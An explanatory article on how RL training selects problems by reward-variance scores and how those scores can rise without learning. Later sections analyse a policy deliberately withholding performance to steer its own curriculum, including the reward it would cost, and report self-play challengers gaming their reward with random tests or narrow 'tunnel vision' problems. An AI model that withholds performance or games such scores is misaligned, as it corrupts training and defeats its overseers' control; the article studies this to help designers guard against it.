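# Designing training-data selection statistics that a policy cannot cheaply influence

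## What is a selection score, and why does the policy have a hand in it?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. A widely used form for language models, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths question with a known result, a coding task with tests, or a puzzle with a target position. The model attempts the problem, the checker returns a reward (usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong), and an optimiser adjusts the model to make rewarded attempts more likely.

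Under the most common training rules, a model learns nothing from a problem it always gets right or always gets wrong, so training systems choose which problems to spend computing time on. Many use a *selection score*, a number for each problem computed from the model's own recent attempts. The resulting mix of problems, which changes during training, is the *curriculum*. Because the score depends on the model's attempts, the model can influence what it trains on next, by accident or, in principle, by design. There is little direct evidence of deliberate manipulation, but a short algebraic argument shows how it is possible.

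The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a problem; for an agent that acts in an environment, it runs from the first move to the last. The *pass rate*, written p, is the probability that a rollout on a given problem succeeds. A trainer can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from a handful of rollouts that the policy generates.

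### Why identical rewards teach nothing

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind much of this work. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares an answer's reward with the reward predicted by a second network, called a critic. GRPO drops the critic and compares each answer's reward with the average across several answers the policy gives to the same problem. This saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, but it usually takes far more samples per problem, because an answer's value now depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

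For a group of G rollouts with rewards R_1 to R_G, each rollout receives an *advantage*:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If two of eight rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The numerator of every advantage is then zero, and the rewards give the optimiser no signal. A set of rollouts that all earn the same reward is called a *silent group*.

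Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with 0/1 rewards and k right answers out of G, the GRPO update on one problem equals σ times a contrast, which is the average direction in parameter space that favours the right answers minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G−k))/G. With eight rollouts, it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when a single rollout differs from the rest, and zero for a silent group. The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out clipping, which limits the size of a step, and the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

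Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculated how often a group would be silent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The share was 44% at the usual group size of eight rollouts, and still 17% at 64. About 11% of the problems had a recorded pass rate of exactly 0 or 1, and for those no group size helps. These figures are for one fixed model, and the share changes during training. In a simulated run that started from the same difficulties, it rose as the learner mastered more problems. A trainer who samples at random therefore wastes more and more of each batch, which is the practical case for a selection score.

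### Two formulas

With 0/1 rewards, the usual scores come down to two expressions in p.

One selection score is the *reward variance*, the spread of rewards between rollouts on the same problem. Since a reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, the average of R² is the success rate p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1−p). It peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and falls to zero when the policy always fails or always succeeds. For a group of G rollouts with k successes, the unbiased estimate is k(G−k)/(G(G−1)). *VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate.

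The other is the chance that a group will be mixed. If rollouts are independent, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1−p)^G, which leaves

1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

for a group with at least one of each. For eight rollouts the two scores compare as follows.

| Pass rate p | p(1−p) | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.992 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.832 |
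| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.337 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.077 |

For G = 2, the second formula reduces to 2p(1−p), which is twice the first. As G grows, the second formula flattens around p = 0.5. At G = 8, it gives nearly the same score to a problem the policy solves half the time and one it solves a third of the time, while p(1−p) separates them more clearly. Both formulas are symmetric around p = 0.5, so a problem the policy solves 95% of the time scores the same as one it solves 5% of the time, and a fall in p from 0.95 raises the score just as a rise from 0.05 does. Neither formula accounts for why a rollout failed.

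### Dropping the silent groups

The simplest use of these quantities is a filter. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularised one under the name dynamic sampling. The trainer draws problems, takes 16 rollouts on each, discards every problem whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing until the batch is full. The selection score is yes if a problem's rollouts include both right and wrong answers, and no otherwise.

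The ByteDance team added its techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any technique. The size of that gain depends partly on the order, because the other techniques were already in use.

Later tests are less favourable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, with groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75 and the filter then held back further improvement. The paper's explanation is that filtering can remove the correct responses and leave inferior ones to compete. That does not fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops whole groups, so the measurement is more credible than the explanation. Jiang and colleagues compared the full DAPO recipe with plain GRPO on two models and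 found that DAPO scored about a point lower on both, averaged over five maths benchmarks.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives a better explanation of possible harm. On a hard problem, nearly every right answer is in a mixed group, because the other answers in the group are wrong. Most wrong answers are in silent groups, which the filter removes. Among the remaining groups, the average push against wrong answers therefore grows without limit as p approaches zero, while the push towards right answers barely changes. As a result, the model learns more to avoid the mistakes it has seen than to repeat its rare successes.

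Filtering also requires extra samples. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of rollouts needed on a problem with pass rate p before both outcomes have appeared. It is 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, which is 3 at p = 0.5 and about 20 at p = 0.05. DAPO discards the problem and draws another instead of sampling it until both outcomes appear. Even this yes-or-no score strongly shapes the curriculum. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that hard problems and very easy ones are the most likely to be discarded, so training drifts towards problems of middling difficulty.

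### Ranking by reward variance

A filter that only checks whether a group is mixed treats one odd rollout out of sixteen the same as an even split, whereas ranking by variance puts the even split higher. After a short warm-up, Jiang and colleagues kept a problem only if its variance was at least 80% of the possible maximum, which for sixteen rollouts means between five and eleven successes. They filled the gaps in the batch with earlier high-scoring problems stored in memory. Their method's average accuracy on the five maths benchmarks was 49.4 with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 41.8 for GRPO, and 57.8 against 50.3 with a model twice the size.

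Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, published in April, carried the idea over to agents that take many turns in an environment. Their filter works like this:

1. The policy makes 16 rollouts on each of 8 problems, 128 in all.
2. For each problem the trainer computes the variance of the 16 total rewards.
3. It ranks the problems from the highest variance to the lowest and sums the variances.
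4. Working down the ranking, it keeps problems until they account for a set fraction of that sum, typically 0.9.
5. It updates the policy on the kept problems only, and rescales the loss so that the size of the step stays comparable.

The fraction is a share of the batch's variance, so the number of problems kept changes from batch to batch. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, an average of 3.2 problems out of 8 were kept. If one problem held nine tenths of a batch's variance, it would be the only one kept. Whether a problem is kept therefore depends on the other problems' scores as well as its own, and anything that raises one score can push other problems out.

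Their reason for filtering goes beyond saving effort. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model and a bonus for varied output, and both act on every rollout, whatever the problem. Wang and colleagues sorted problems into six groups by reward variance and found that the gradient from reward grew with variance, while the gradient from the penalty and bonus stayed flat. The penalty and bonus therefore dominate on low-variance problems, and they argue that this pushes the model towards stock reasoning that ignores the question. They call this template collapse and track it with a monitor based on mutual information.

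The gains were broad but uneven. Each number below is the best success rate without the filter, in per cent, followed in brackets by the change from adding it. The four tasks are Sokoban, a slippery grid walk called FrozenLake, a set of maths questions and the arithmetic game Countdown. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm and size of Qwen2.5 model | Sokoban | Average of four tasks |
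|---|---|---|
| PPO, 3B | 12.9 (+16.0) | 67.6 (+6.9) |
| DAPO, 3B | 16.2 (+5.1) | 67.4 (+2.9) |
| GRPO, 3B | 12.1 (+9.0) | 67.5 (+2.4) |
| Dr. GRPO, 3B | 12.1 (−0.4) | 55.8 (+0.8) |
| PPO, 0.5B | 3.3 (+22.9) | 14.0 (+5.5) |
| PPO, 1.5B | 17.0 (+6.2) | 47.6 (+4.1) |
| PPO, 7B | 42.4 (+4.9) | 77.3 (+4.1) |

(The published average for GRPO is +3.7, but the four task changes beside it average +2.4, the figure given here.)

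Every average rose, but much of the gain came from Sokoban. For the smallest model, the other three tasks stayed level or slipped a little, and under GRPO the filter lowered the FrozenLake score by three points. To predict when filtering will help, Wang and colleagues suggest a quick check of whether variance differs much from problem to problem. In two Sokoban settings, the standard deviation of the variances exceeded their mean, and the filter added 3 to 5 points. In a FrozenLake setting, the standard deviation was a third of the mean, and the filter lowered the score by 5 points. Three settings are little evidence for a rule, but the reasoning makes sense, because a filter discards data more or less at random when all the scores are alike. The filter also cut the time per training step by 26% to 41%, since fewer rollouts entered the update.

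Two further experiments give evidence about whether variance measures anything real. One trained separate runs on high-variance and low-variance subsets of the data, and the other added randomness to the environment.

In the maths setting, rewards are 0 or 1, so the true variance cannot exceed 0.25. Sokoban's rewards are graded, and the variances there ranged from 0.05 to about 6.5. With graded rewards, the maximum variance depends on the gap between the highest and lowest totals a rollout can receive, so a policy that mixes very good attempts with very bad ones can change the score far more than it could with 0/1 rewards.

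### Learnability in environment design

The score p(1−p) predates its use on language models. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) derived it in two simple learning settings. The derivation started from the zone of proximal development, an idea in educational psychology that learners progress fastest on tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy. The score then spread through unsupervised environment design, which treats training as a game between an agent and an adversary that picks the agent's levels, such as mazes or obstacle courses.

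Work in that field had mostly aimed to select levels by *regret*, the gap between the agent's result on a level and the best possible result. Nobody has the best possible policy needed to compute regret, so practitioners used approximations. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two popular ones on 2,500 robot-navigation levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. One did not correlate with p(1−p) and correlated slightly with the success rate itself. The other correlated weakly with p(1−p), but was so noisy that mastered levels also got high priority. Agents were spending much of their time on levels they could already solve. This is an early case of a selection score diverging from what its designers meant it to measure without any manipulation.

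Their replacement, Sampling For Learnability, scores levels directly by p(1−p). By default, the current policy tries 5,000 random levels and the trainer stores the 1,000 with the highest scores. The trainer then runs 50 updates on batches drawn half from that store and half from new random levels, and rebuilds the store. The method outperformed the regret-based ones in four test domains. Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance of a useful success and 1−p as the room left for improvement. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) extended the score to graded outcomes by treating it as the variance of returns. They recomputed it from the policy before every round of training.

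*LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) applied learnability to language models. Its trainer draws four times as many candidate questions as it needs, generates eight rollouts on each, and trains on the questions with the highest learnability, p(1−p). Across five pairings of algorithm and dataset, final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 points, and the runs matched the baseline's best result in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer training steps. In the smaller set-ups, however, the method generated about four times as many rollouts per step, so fewer steps did not mean fewer rollouts.

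They also give the best theoretical argument for the score. For a small update, the improvement is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Under an independence-like assumption, that squared length is at most the reward variance times a factor that depends on the network. Low variance therefore guarantees that a step achieves little, but a step can also achieve little when variance is high, and every failure of a variance score is a case of this.

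In GRPO, however, dividing by the standard deviation σ removes variance from the bound, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge. Bay and Yearick's identity still has a factor of σ in the GRPO update. The two results are compatible because σ multiplies a contrast that can grow when one kind of answer is rare.

### The loop

All these methods share one cycle:

1. The policy produces rollouts on candidate problems, and the checker turns them into rewards.
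2. The trainer computes a score for each problem from those rewards.
3. A rule picks the training problems by their scores.
4. The optimiser updates the policy on the chosen problems, which changes its pass rates and so the next round of scores.

*ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) writes the last step as π(t+1) = A(π(t), D(t)), where π(t) is the policy at round t, D(t) holds the selected problems with their rollouts and rewards, and A is any standard update. It notes that the trainer gets feedback only on the problems it selected, so the value of the rest stays unknown. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes the loop as endogenous, meaning that each problem's value shifts over time, partly because of the learner's updates and the trainer's choices.

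In the formulas above, the designer fixes G and the policy's behaviour determines k, so the policy can influence the selection score only through k. This influence requires no intent, because ordinary learning changes k all the time, as it should. Nothing in the GRPO update rewards the policy for a higher selection score.

The methods differ in whether training penalizes a policy for failing some rollouts to influence the score. DAPO and RAGEN-2 train on the same rollouts that they score, so failures in a kept group receive negative advantages and the next update discourages them. Sampling For Learnability uses its scoring rollouts only for scoring, so a failure there can raise or lower the score, but the lost reward never reaches an update. *LILO*'s small set-ups reuse the scoring rollouts for training, while its large ones draw many fresh rollouts. This difference follows from the published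 algorithms alone, and none of these papers measures how much it matters.

Wang and colleagues list as a limitation of their filter that a "capable model could game the filtering criterion by artificially inflating reward variance". They say this risk deserves monitoring over long training runs, but they report no case of it. *Inflation* here means a rise in the selection score with no matching rise in what the policy can learn from the problem.

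## How can a score rise without anything being learned?

Reward variance measures how uneven a policy's rewards are across attempts at one problem, whatever the cause. Luck in the environment, errors in the checker, and a policy's failures on problems it is able to solve can all raise p(1−p) just as a problem of the right difficulty would, but they differ in how much reward the policy loses and how long they last.

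### Skill and luck in one number

If a response earns the same reward every time it is graded, any difference in reward between rollouts comes from differences between the responses, and the policy can learn from it by making the better ones more likely. If the reward changes when the same response is graded again, some of the difference between rollouts is luck.

The law of total variance, which *RC-GRPO* (2026) uses in a proof about GRPO groups, separates the two. For one problem, let R be the reward, z the response, and μ(z) the average reward that z would earn over many repeats. Then

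Var(R) = Var(μ(z)) + E[Var(R | z)]

Var(μ(z)) is the spread in average reward between responses, which the policy can learn from. E[Var(R | z)] is the randomness in the reward that remains once the response is fixed, and it does not help the policy learn which responses are better.

Three problems can each have a pass rate of 0.5, and so a selection score of 0.25, but differ in how much of that score is learnable. On an arithmetic problem with a known answer, a given response always gets the same grade, so all 0.25 is learnable. On a bet on a fair coin, all 0.25 is luck. On a game where half the policy's responses win 90% of the time and the other half win 10% of the time, 0.16 is learnable and 0.09 is luck. Larger groups of responses give a more precise estimate of the total, but separating the learnable part from luck requires grading the same response at least twice.

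Wang and colleagues model the reward as μ(z) plus noise that averages zero for every response, so the noise adds nothing to the expected gradient, but it doesn't cancel within a single group. Suppose a policy gives sixteen sound answers and one gets no reward because of a crash. GRPO then assigns that answer an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26, so the update strongly discourages a good answer. Wang and colleagues also show that updates with no consistent direction still move the parameters away from where they started, by an expected squared distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Training on noise therefore does some damage as well as wasting computation.

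They also prove that the ratio of signal to noise in the update is at most √G times the square root of the reward variance, divided by the standard deviation of the luck, where G is the number of rollouts. This upper bound is loose where it matters, on problems whose rewards vary only through luck. Reward variance includes the luck, so the bound for these problems is √G, or 4 with sixteen rollouts, while the true ratio is zero. Luck contributes nothing to the expected gradient, so the same proof works with only the learnable part of the reward variance in the numerator, which gives a bound of zero for these problems.

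Bay and Yearick's identity leads to the same result. When luck alone decides which responses succeed, successes and failures don't differ in kind, so the contrast between them averages zero and a score of 0.25 produces no learning. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) derive the same form for the expected gradient, but leave graded and noisy rewards to future work.

### Luck in the environment

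Wang and colleagues tested the effect of luck in FrozenLake, the slippery grid walk, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In their standard version, 2% of moves don't go as intended. They varied this randomness from 0% to 100% and trained with and without the variance filter. Median success fell in both cases as randomness increased. The filter had a clear advantage up to 50% randomness but not at 80% to 100%.

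That fits the split but doesn't isolate its effect, because a game that is almost all chance leaves little for any method to learn, and this alone could close the gap. The filter's tolerance up to 50% is easier to explain. The filter compares problems with one another, so luck that adds about the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. Luck does harm when some problems depend on it much more than the problems they are compared with.

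Coding tasks have luck of this uneven kind, but it is usually small. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the tests on 1,929 finished pieces of work by coding agents. Rebuilding the software images changed the majority verdict of three runs in 16 cases, or 0.83%. Verdicts that flipped at that rate would contribute less than 0.01 to the reward variance.

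However, those re-runs start from a finished patch, so they miss anything that goes wrong while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) covers that stage. The company ran one Claude model on the same command-line tasks under six resource settings, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict memory and processor limits to 0.5% with no limits. If crashes hit 5.8% of attempts at a problem the policy otherwise always solves, that problem would score 0.055, higher than a problem with a true pass rate of 95%. A group of sixteen attempts would contain both passes and failures 62% of the time.

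This example is somewhat pessimistic, because most of the attempts that crashed under the strictest limits would have failed anyway. Some crashes also result from a model's choices rather than luck, and a policy can learn to avoid those. On one task, some models began by installing a large set of Python libraries and ran out of memory, while a solution written from scratch fitted within the limit.

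Selecting tasks with mixed results gives flaky tasks a growing share of the training data, because tasks drop out once the policy masters them, while flaky ones remain. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reran the tests three times on each candidate task from the SWE-Gym collection and discarded 6.8% of the pool for inconsistent results. At that rate, a pool of 1,000 tasks would contain 68 flaky ones. If these always give mixed groups, and 400 of the other tasks also do, the flaky tasks make up 15% of what a filter like DAPO's keeps. Once the policy has mastered all but 50 of those 400, the flaky tasks make up 58%.

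### Errors in the checker

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates in one number, Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Let J be the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. If errors are random and c is the true chance of a right answer, the pass rate is q = (false-positive rate) + J·c, and the score is q(1−q). By the law of total variance, only J²·c(1−c) of that score reflects the difference between right and wrong answers.

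Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Here is how those rates would change the measured pass rate on a problem the policy truly solves 95% of the time.

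| Checker | J | Score | Part due to right versus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Rule-based | 0.90 | 0.127 | 0.038 |
| Model as judge | 0.50 | 0.152 | 0.012 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

On a nearly mastered problem, a worse checker raises the score but shrinks the gradient, so the policy learns less. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives that random checker errors scale the Dr. GRPO update by exactly J, the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. In Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO, learning stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. Their training runs on Python tasks showed the reversal where they had predicted it.

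The table treats errors as random, but most real errors follow patterns. An error that depends on wording or format adds to the learnable part of the variance, and the policy learns something other than the task from it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal sums with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. When the keyword was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the models learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Rewards differed between rollouts while only some contained the keyword, so a variance score would have rated these problems as informative even as accuracy collapsed.

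Rejecting right answers in a consistent pattern did less harm in the same experiments. The models dropped the rejected format and then learned normally. Such rejections can still be common in some settings. Ding and colleagues rebuilt an offline grader with only the software packages used by the reference solution, and tested it on tasks chosen because trouble was likely. It rejected 6 of 15 patches that the official tests had accepted, and all six passed once the packages they used were available. Length limits have a similar effect, since an answer that runs out of room scores zero even if its reasoning was sound.

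A trainer cannot detect reversed rewards from the selection score p(1−p). If every reward on a question is reversed, p becomes 1−p and the score stays the same, but the update now favours wrong answers. Training can tolerate many such reversals. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model, with the rewards reversed on 40% of its questions, still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards.

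### Withholding and what it costs

*Withholding* means performing below one's ability, whatever the cause or motive. If a policy that could pass a problem 95% of the time passes it only 50% of the time, its score rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, but it loses 0.45 of reward per rollout. That loss is the *cost of influence*, the reward a policy gives up to move its selection score by a given amount.

When a policy able to pass at rate a shows a lower rate s, it loses a − s in pass rate and its score rises by (a − s)(a + s − 1). The average loss per unit of score gained is therefore 1/(a + s − 1), or 2.2 in the example. The loss per unit is smallest for the first steps down, at about 1.1 when the pass rate is 95%, and it grows without limit as the pass rate nears one half. A policy rarely needs the maximum score, so here are the losses required for some more modest goals, starting from an ability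 of 95%.

| Goal | Pass rate shown | Reward given up per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Double the score | 0.894 | 0.056 |
| Be mixed in 9 of 10 groups of sixteen, and so pass DAPO's filter | 0.866 | 0.084 |
| Reach 80% of the maximum variance, the threshold in VCRL | 0.724 | 0.226 |
| Reach the maximum | 0.500 | 0.450 |

A yes-or-no filter is thus much cheaper to influence than a variance threshold. Under a ranking the price varies from batch to batch.

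Withholding can raise the score only for problems the policy solves more than half the time. For problems it solves less often, a lower pass rate lowers the score, so the policy can raise the score only by solving them more often, which is what the designer wants.

How much the policy gains from its loss also varies by method. Wang and colleagues point out that their filter acts after sampling and only masks gradients, so a high score determines whether a group counts in the current update but does not directly affect which problems come next. Under Sampling For Learnability, the same loss has an effect for 50 updates, even though it never reaches the optimiser.

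### Does withholding undo itself?

There is a good argument that withholding can't last. In a mixed group every failure gets a negative advantage and every success a positive one, so each update moves the policy back towards its ability. Rad and colleagues give this a speed. Their simplest model has one problem, responses that are either good or bad, and a perfect checker. Under GRPO the pass rate then follows

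dp/dt = η [p(1−p)]^(3/2)

where η is the learning rate. The climb is fastest at p = 0.5, about twelve times as fast as at 0.95, and the policy gets from 50% back to 95% sooner than it gets from 95% to 99%. So the drop that gives the highest selection score also brings the strongest correction, and a trainer who then picks the problem more often speeds the correction up.

This seems right for the ordinary case, where rewards are 0/1, the checker is sound, and the rollouts used for scoring also enter the update. It also requires groups that contain both successes and failures, and the successes must differ from the failures in something the policy did.

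A policy that always fails a problem never produces a mixed group. In the equation above, training cannot change a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. Near 0, training can still correct the policy, but it rarely does because few groups are mixed. Failing this consistently lowers the problem's score to almost nothing, so it doesn't inflate the score, but it does change which problems are selected. Under a rule that keeps problems until they hold a set share of the batch's variance, lowering one problem's score makes room for others whose scores haven't changed. The policy gives up its whole pass rate on the problem, but the effect lasts. Failing only some of the time gives up less, but training is more likely to correct it because more groups are mixed.

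The argument also fails, for a different reason, when success depends on luck. Suppose a grid walk offers a safe path and a short cut over ice that works half the time. If the policy sometimes takes each path, the safe attempts earn more on average and the update favours them. If it always takes the short cut, it succeeds half the time, which maximises its score, p(1−p). But the successes and failures then contain the same moves, so the update can't separate them and the policy doesn't change, apart from random drift. The policy's only fault is that it relies on luck, and no single failure shows that. This looks like the most durable way to keep p(1−p) high. A checker with J near zero has the same effect.

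A deliberate slip inside a long answer is a milder case. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so the penalty for one false step also falls on the thousands of sound steps around it. Training still corrects the slip, but it may take many groups to single it out.

Graded rewards also weaken the argument, because a policy can create high variance by failing only rarely. In the Sokoban puzzles that Wang and colleagues used, the agent receives 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 per move. Solving a one-box puzzle therefore yields about 11 more than an equally long attempt that achieves nothing. A policy that fails this way one time in twenty loses 5% of that reward but produces a variance of 0.0475 × 11², or about 5.7. A task scored 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so in a mixed batch, selection by variance would favor the puzzle over all such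 tasks.

Widening the gap between the two rewards raises the score faster than it strengthens the update against the rare failure. The score grows with the square of the gap. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the size of the gap out of the advantages, so the update against the failure is only as strong as it would be with 0/1 rewards. Without that division, the update grows in proportion to the gap. A trainer could remove much of the problem by rescaling rewards before computing the variance.

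All of this is derivation. Rad and colleagues tested their equations against faulty checkers, not against a policy that withholds.

### Who would inflate a score?

Training doesn't reward an ordinary policy for a high selection score. The update makes rewarded responses more likely, while the score affects only which problems the trainer picks. The update doesn't account for how the policy's behaviour affects later rounds of training through that choice. A policy that gave up 0.45 of reward per rollout to increase the variance would get no reward for the variance. A score can therefore be inflated only by accident, by a learner that is rewarded for the score, or by a model that understands its training and has preferences about the outcome.

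Accidents are by far the most likely cause. A flaky test, a crash or an unreliable judge raises the score without any response from the policy, and selection then keeps returning to the same problems. The policy may also drift into a habit, such as the risky shortcut, and face no pressure to drop it.

Some learners are rewarded for raising the score. For example, a challenger, a model that writes problems for another model to solve, may receive more reward when the solver's results are split. Ordinary training then pushes the challenger towards anything that splits them. Such a learner can gain reward by influencing the score, rather than having to give some up.

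The remaining possibility, that the model raises the score deliberately, requires much more of it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) list what a model needs in order to resist training on purpose. It must be aware that it is being trained, tend to reason strategically, be able to find a plan that works, be ready to act on it, and behave in a way that survives the updates. Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove such behaviour, since some models they had trained to underperform kept doing so through further training. Raising a selection score would be harder still. The model would have to know or guess the selection rule, and on most problems it would have to hold its pass rate near the middle, where the update counteracts this most strongly.

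## Has any learner been seen doing it?

Several teams have observed a learner that is rewarded for a selection score raising it without helping anyone learn, and have measured the damage. Beyond that, there is much less evidence. In environment design, scores have failed to measure what they were meant to even with no learner influencing them. The policies that deliberately withheld in experiments did so because researchers trained them to.

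### What a challenger earns

In self-play for language models, a challenger writes problems and a solver attempts them. Both learn by reinforcement, and the challenger's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. In many of these systems, one network plays both roles under different prompts, so the model is rewarded based on the difficulty of its own training problems.

*Absolute Zero* (2025), a system in which one model writes and solves coding tasks, uses a simple version. The challenger earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver never succeeds. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, adapted this to software repair. Their model receives a working code repository. As challenger, it plants a bug and weakens the tests so that the bug escapes them. As solver, it repairs the bug. If s is the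 share of attempts that succeed, the challenger earns

- −1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks,
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

Read literally, the formula favours the smallest solve rate above zero. But the solver makes only eight attempts, and eight attempts at a very hard problem usually all fail. The challenger therefore does best by maximising its expected reward. If the true solve rate is p and the solver makes G attempts, the number of successes k follows a binomial distribution, and the expected reward is

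R(p) = Σ C(G,k) p^k (1−p)^(G−k) r(k/G), summed over k from 0 to G,

where C(G,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of G and r is the reward above. This is a polynomial of degree G in p. For a valid bug it simplifies to

R(p) = 1 − 1.8 [p + (1−p)^G]

The second term in the bracket is the chance that every attempt fails. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best solve rate of 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)), which is 0.26 for eight attempts.

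| True solve rate p | Reward formula at exactly that rate | Expected reward from eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Wei and colleagues put the optimal solve rate at around 0.2. The difference hardly matters, because the curve is nearly flat there. The size of the penalty doesn't affect the optimal rate, but the number of attempts does. With sixteen attempts, it falls to 0.17.

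### Two ways to hit the target without teaching

A challenger can reach its optimum by finding bugs of the right difficulty, as the designers hope. Wei and colleagues describe two other ways to reach it.

One strategy is to make the outcome random. If the challenger may edit the tests, it can write one that passes at random with the probability that maximizes its reward. Nothing the solver learns will change the pass rate, so the challenger keeps earning the maximum. A rule that the same code must always get the same result doesn't prevent this, because the challenger can compute the "random" number from the text of the submitted code. Each attempt then has a fixed outcome, but different attempts have different ones. Grading a response twice exposes ordinary randomness but doesn't detect this version, because all the variance lies between responses, in no pattern that the solver could learn.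 If the challenger can't edit the tests, it can put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the rest of the code until the solver can't find it.

The other way, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, needs much less freedom. The challenger picks one kind of difficulty and keeps adjusting it. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the challenger can lengthen the numbers whenever the solver improves. It can also chain problems together and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each problem right 80% of the time, it solves a chain of six about 26% of the time. Once it reaches 95% on each, a chain of 26 problems brings the solve rate back to about 26%. The solver learns something at first, but only within a narrow range of problems, and the solve rate doesn't show how narrow that range is.

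Wei and colleagues do not report seeing either strategy in their own training. They also doubt that a challenger unaware of its situation would find the first one, however capable it was.

They trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, and the result looks more like a weak challenger than one gaming its reward. When the prompt simply asked for a bug, the challenger tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. These changes don't help its reward, because it earns −0.8 if the solver fixes the bug every time. Prompts that told the challenger to remove large pieces of code, or to undo past changes, gave better training.

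Wei and colleagues also replaced the challenger's reward with one that ignored the solver and depended only on the validity checks. The solver's results on 1,231 test tasks hardly changed. Their explanation is that the challenger can learn little about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number based on eight attempts. If so, the challenger in these runs had barely learned to influence the solve rate, let alone game it. More attempts per bug or a longer run might change that, but Wei and colleagues advise against pushing the challenger that far. They recommend grounding it in large, varied collections of real code and keeping it close to its original instructions.

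### Programs with unpredictable output

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest observed match to the random test. One model wrote short Python programs as the challenger and predicted what they would print as the solver. The challenger's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight attempts. In some runs, a gate executed each program twice and admitted it to the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output both times. In the other runs, any readable program entered the pool.

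The untrained model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly. Training with the gate raised accuracy to between 67% and 71%, while training without it reduced accuracy to below 1% in all four runs. In the two ungated runs that graded the solver against the true output, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on side effects, how Python displays decimals, or a random setting that changes between executions.

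Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small invented language where every program yields one definite whole number. There, the ungated solvers graded against true outputs ended at 50% and 58%, close to their starting point of 53%. The comparison links the collapse in the earlier runs to ambiguous programs rather than to removing the gate itself. Separately, in both languages, a solver rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong.

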